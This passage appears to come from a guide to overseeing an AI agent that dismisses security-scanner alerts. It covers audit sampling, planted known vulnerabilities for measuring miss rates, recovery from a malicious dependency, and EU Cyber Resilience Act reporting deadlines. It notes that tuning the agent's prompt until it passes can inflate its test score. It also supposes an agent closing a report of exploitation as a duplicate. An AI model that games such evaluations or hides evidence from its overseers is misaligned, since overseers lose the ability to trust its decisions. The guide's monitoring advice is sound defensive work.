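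Every dismissal of a critical vulnerability is worth checking, because a random sample can miss them. If 12 of the 865 dismissals concern critical vulnerabilities, a random sample of 100 has a 23% chance of including none of them. Checking all 12 takes two hours. Sampling makes sense for less serious findings, because there are too many to read and one mistake does less harm.

A team that doesn't yet know where its agent fails can start with equal samples from each type, then shift more of the checking to the types where it finds mistakes.

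### Planting cases with known answers

A team can measure the agent's miss rate directly by testing the agent on vulnerabilities that the team has already confirmed and fixed. For each one, the team can restore the code from just before the fix in a private copy of the repository and send the original alert through the normal pipeline. The miss rate is the share of these cases that the agent dismisses.

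The test set should also include the repaired versions, along with the alerts that the repairs make false. Otherwise an agent that never dismisses anything would get a perfect score.

Testing an agent with planted cases takes far fewer reviews than randomly sampling its dismissals, because every planted vulnerability can reveal a miss. If the agent dismisses none of 59 planted vulnerabilities, the upper bound on its miss rate for cases of that kind is 5%, at 95% confidence. With random sampling, if an agent missed five of the 100 real vulnerabilities in a scan, those five would be among about 848 dismissals. Reviewers would have to check about 380 dismissals to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the five.

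Planted cases resemble flaws the team already knows about. If nobody on the team has ever recognised a certain kind of vulnerability, the test set won't include it, and the agent could dismiss every real example without affecting its score. Reviewing a random sample of real dismissals can catch these mistakes, provided the reviewer recognises the vulnerability.

A score can also be too high for other reasons. The model may have seen a public vulnerability and its fix in training, so recent cases from private code are better. If developers adjust the agent's prompt until it passes, they need a second set of cases not used for tuning. A case that starts with a ready-made alert doesn't test whether the scanner silently drops files. To test that, the team has to plant the vulnerable code in the copy and check whether the scanner finds it.

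### Recovering from a bad merge

If an upgrade breaks something, redeploying the old version usually fixes the problem, apart from any data the faulty version damaged. But if the upgrade contained malware that ran, the team has to assume the attacker still has whatever the malware took.

Trent (2026), in *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach*, advises assuming that every build machine and developer's computer that installed a malicious package is compromised. In some recent attacks, the malware added the attacker's login keys or replaced ordinary programs with fake ones, and removing the package wouldn't have undone either change. Trent also cites research by the security company Qualys on an attack in which cancelling the installation didn't help once the install script had started.

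The following order combines Trent's advice with the earlier cases.

1. **Stop the automation.** The team pauses the agent, the update bot and automatic merging, and blocks the bad version so that nothing can install it again. It disconnects the affected machines and stops using them for builds.

2. **Identify the affected builds.** A search of lockfile histories and build logs shows which machines installed the version and when. It has to include pull requests that nobody merged, developers' computers and the agent's own machine. The installed files aren't a reliable guide, because malware can clean up after itself, as it did in the axios attack. This should be a quick search. If the answer isn't clear within an hour or so, the team should assume that all machines that could have installed the version did.

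3. **Replace the credentials.** Trent recommends revoking every secret that the affected machines could reach before starting a detailed investigation, and doing so from a clean computer. New passwords typed on an infected machine could go straight to the attacker. The team then checks that the old credentials fail and reads the cloud provider's logs for the whole period of exposure. Signs of misuse include new user roles, a sudden listing of all storage, and bulk downloads of stored secrets.

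4. **Restore a known lockfile.** It should date from before the bad version first appeared. The team rebuilds the machines from a trusted image, empties the caches and installs exactly what the lockfile lists. An old lockfile can bring back old vulnerabilities. GitHub doesn't let users reopen alerts that were closed as fixed, so the team has to check that each returning flaw has an open alert.

5. **Re-examine related decisions.** Whatever let the bad version through may have let others through too. The team looks for merges under the same rule and dismissals by the same version of the agent. If the compromised package was a scanner, all of its reports from that period are suspect. The case then joins the planted tests, and the agent has to pass them before the team turns it on again.

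If the team can't tell whether a bad upgrade was malicious, it should follow all five steps. Replacing credentials unnecessarily takes some working time, but a stolen credential left active could let the attacker publish the next release.

### Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

A wrong dismissal can also have legal consequences. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain security problems in their products. The Act covers software and hardware that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), it usually doesn't cover software that runs remotely and that users only access. The web shop is therefore probably exempt. If the company also sold its shop software to other retailers to install on their own servers, the Act would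 cover that product.

Article 14 of the Act requires reports of actively exploited vulnerabilities in the product and of severe incidents affecting its security. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it without the system owner's permission.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
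| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

The reports go to a national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the duty applies to products already on the market, including those the manufacturer no longer supports.

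SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) summarises the European Commission's non-binding guidance in three questions: whether the product contains the vulnerable code, whether that code is reachable in the product, and whether anyone is exploiting it there. The 24-hour period starts when an initial assessment establishes with a reasonable degree of certainty that the answer to all three is yes. A published vulnerability in a dependency isn't enough to start it, and neither is published attack code without evidence that someone has used it.

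Reachability is also something agents often get wrong. Suppose the company's agent dismissed the Paperleaf alert in August because the standard invoice in its shop software contains only order numbers. But one retailer had changed a setting to print company names. On a Monday morning in October, that retailer reports an invoice containing the contents of a server file. At 2 p.m., a developer confirms from the logs that an outsider exploited the flaw.

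The company must send the early warning by 2 p.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 2 p.m. on Thursday. These deadlines apply even though the flaw has been public since the summer. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the reporting duty covers newly discovered exploitation of a vulnerability the manufacturer already knew about. The August dismissal doesn't itself break the reporting rule, because nobody at the company knew of an attack then.

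The company would be in a weaker position if the agent had closed the retailer's message as a duplicate of the dismissed alert. Under the guidance, manufacturers are expected to assess suspicious signals without delay, and a regulator might not accept that the company was unaware of a report its own system had received. Evidence of exploitation should therefore always go to a person, even if the agent has already dismissed the flaw.

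Good dismissal records help here too. Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to record the basis for each decision, including decisions not to report. SCHUTZWERK recommends recording when the company became reasonably certain. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), ENISA's reporting platform didn't store that time at launch, so manufacturers have to prove it from their own records.

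The platform's countdown can also show the wrong deadline. As of 15 October, it showed the fuller notification as due 48 hours after the early warning. If the company sent its warning at 4 p.m. on Monday, the platform would show a deadline of 4 p.m. on Wednesday, 22 hours before the legal deadline. An agent can draft the report, but someone has to submit it through the website with a personal account because ENISA has no API for submitting reports.

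A malicious dependency may be reportable as a severe incident, because the Act's definition includes incidents "capable of leading to" malicious code in a product or in a user's systems. Brombach (2026), in *CRA Reporting*, takes this to mean that an incident confined to a development environment matters only if it could compromise systems in use. Malware on an isolated test machine would probably not count, but malware on the machine that builds and signs the company's releases could, even if no customer has received a bad version.

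Fines for breaking the reporting rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* notes that micro and small enterprises still have to report but can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. The exemption doesn't cover the later reports.

Most of the Act's other obligations begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to document the vulnerabilities they learn of, and tell a component's maintainers when they identify a flaw in it. They won't have to patch every vulnerability. The European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* gives the example of a Wi-Fi router with a vulnerable library that its software never calls. The manufacturer may decide against a special update, but the Commission may expect it to document the flaw and remove the unused library in the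 next regular release.
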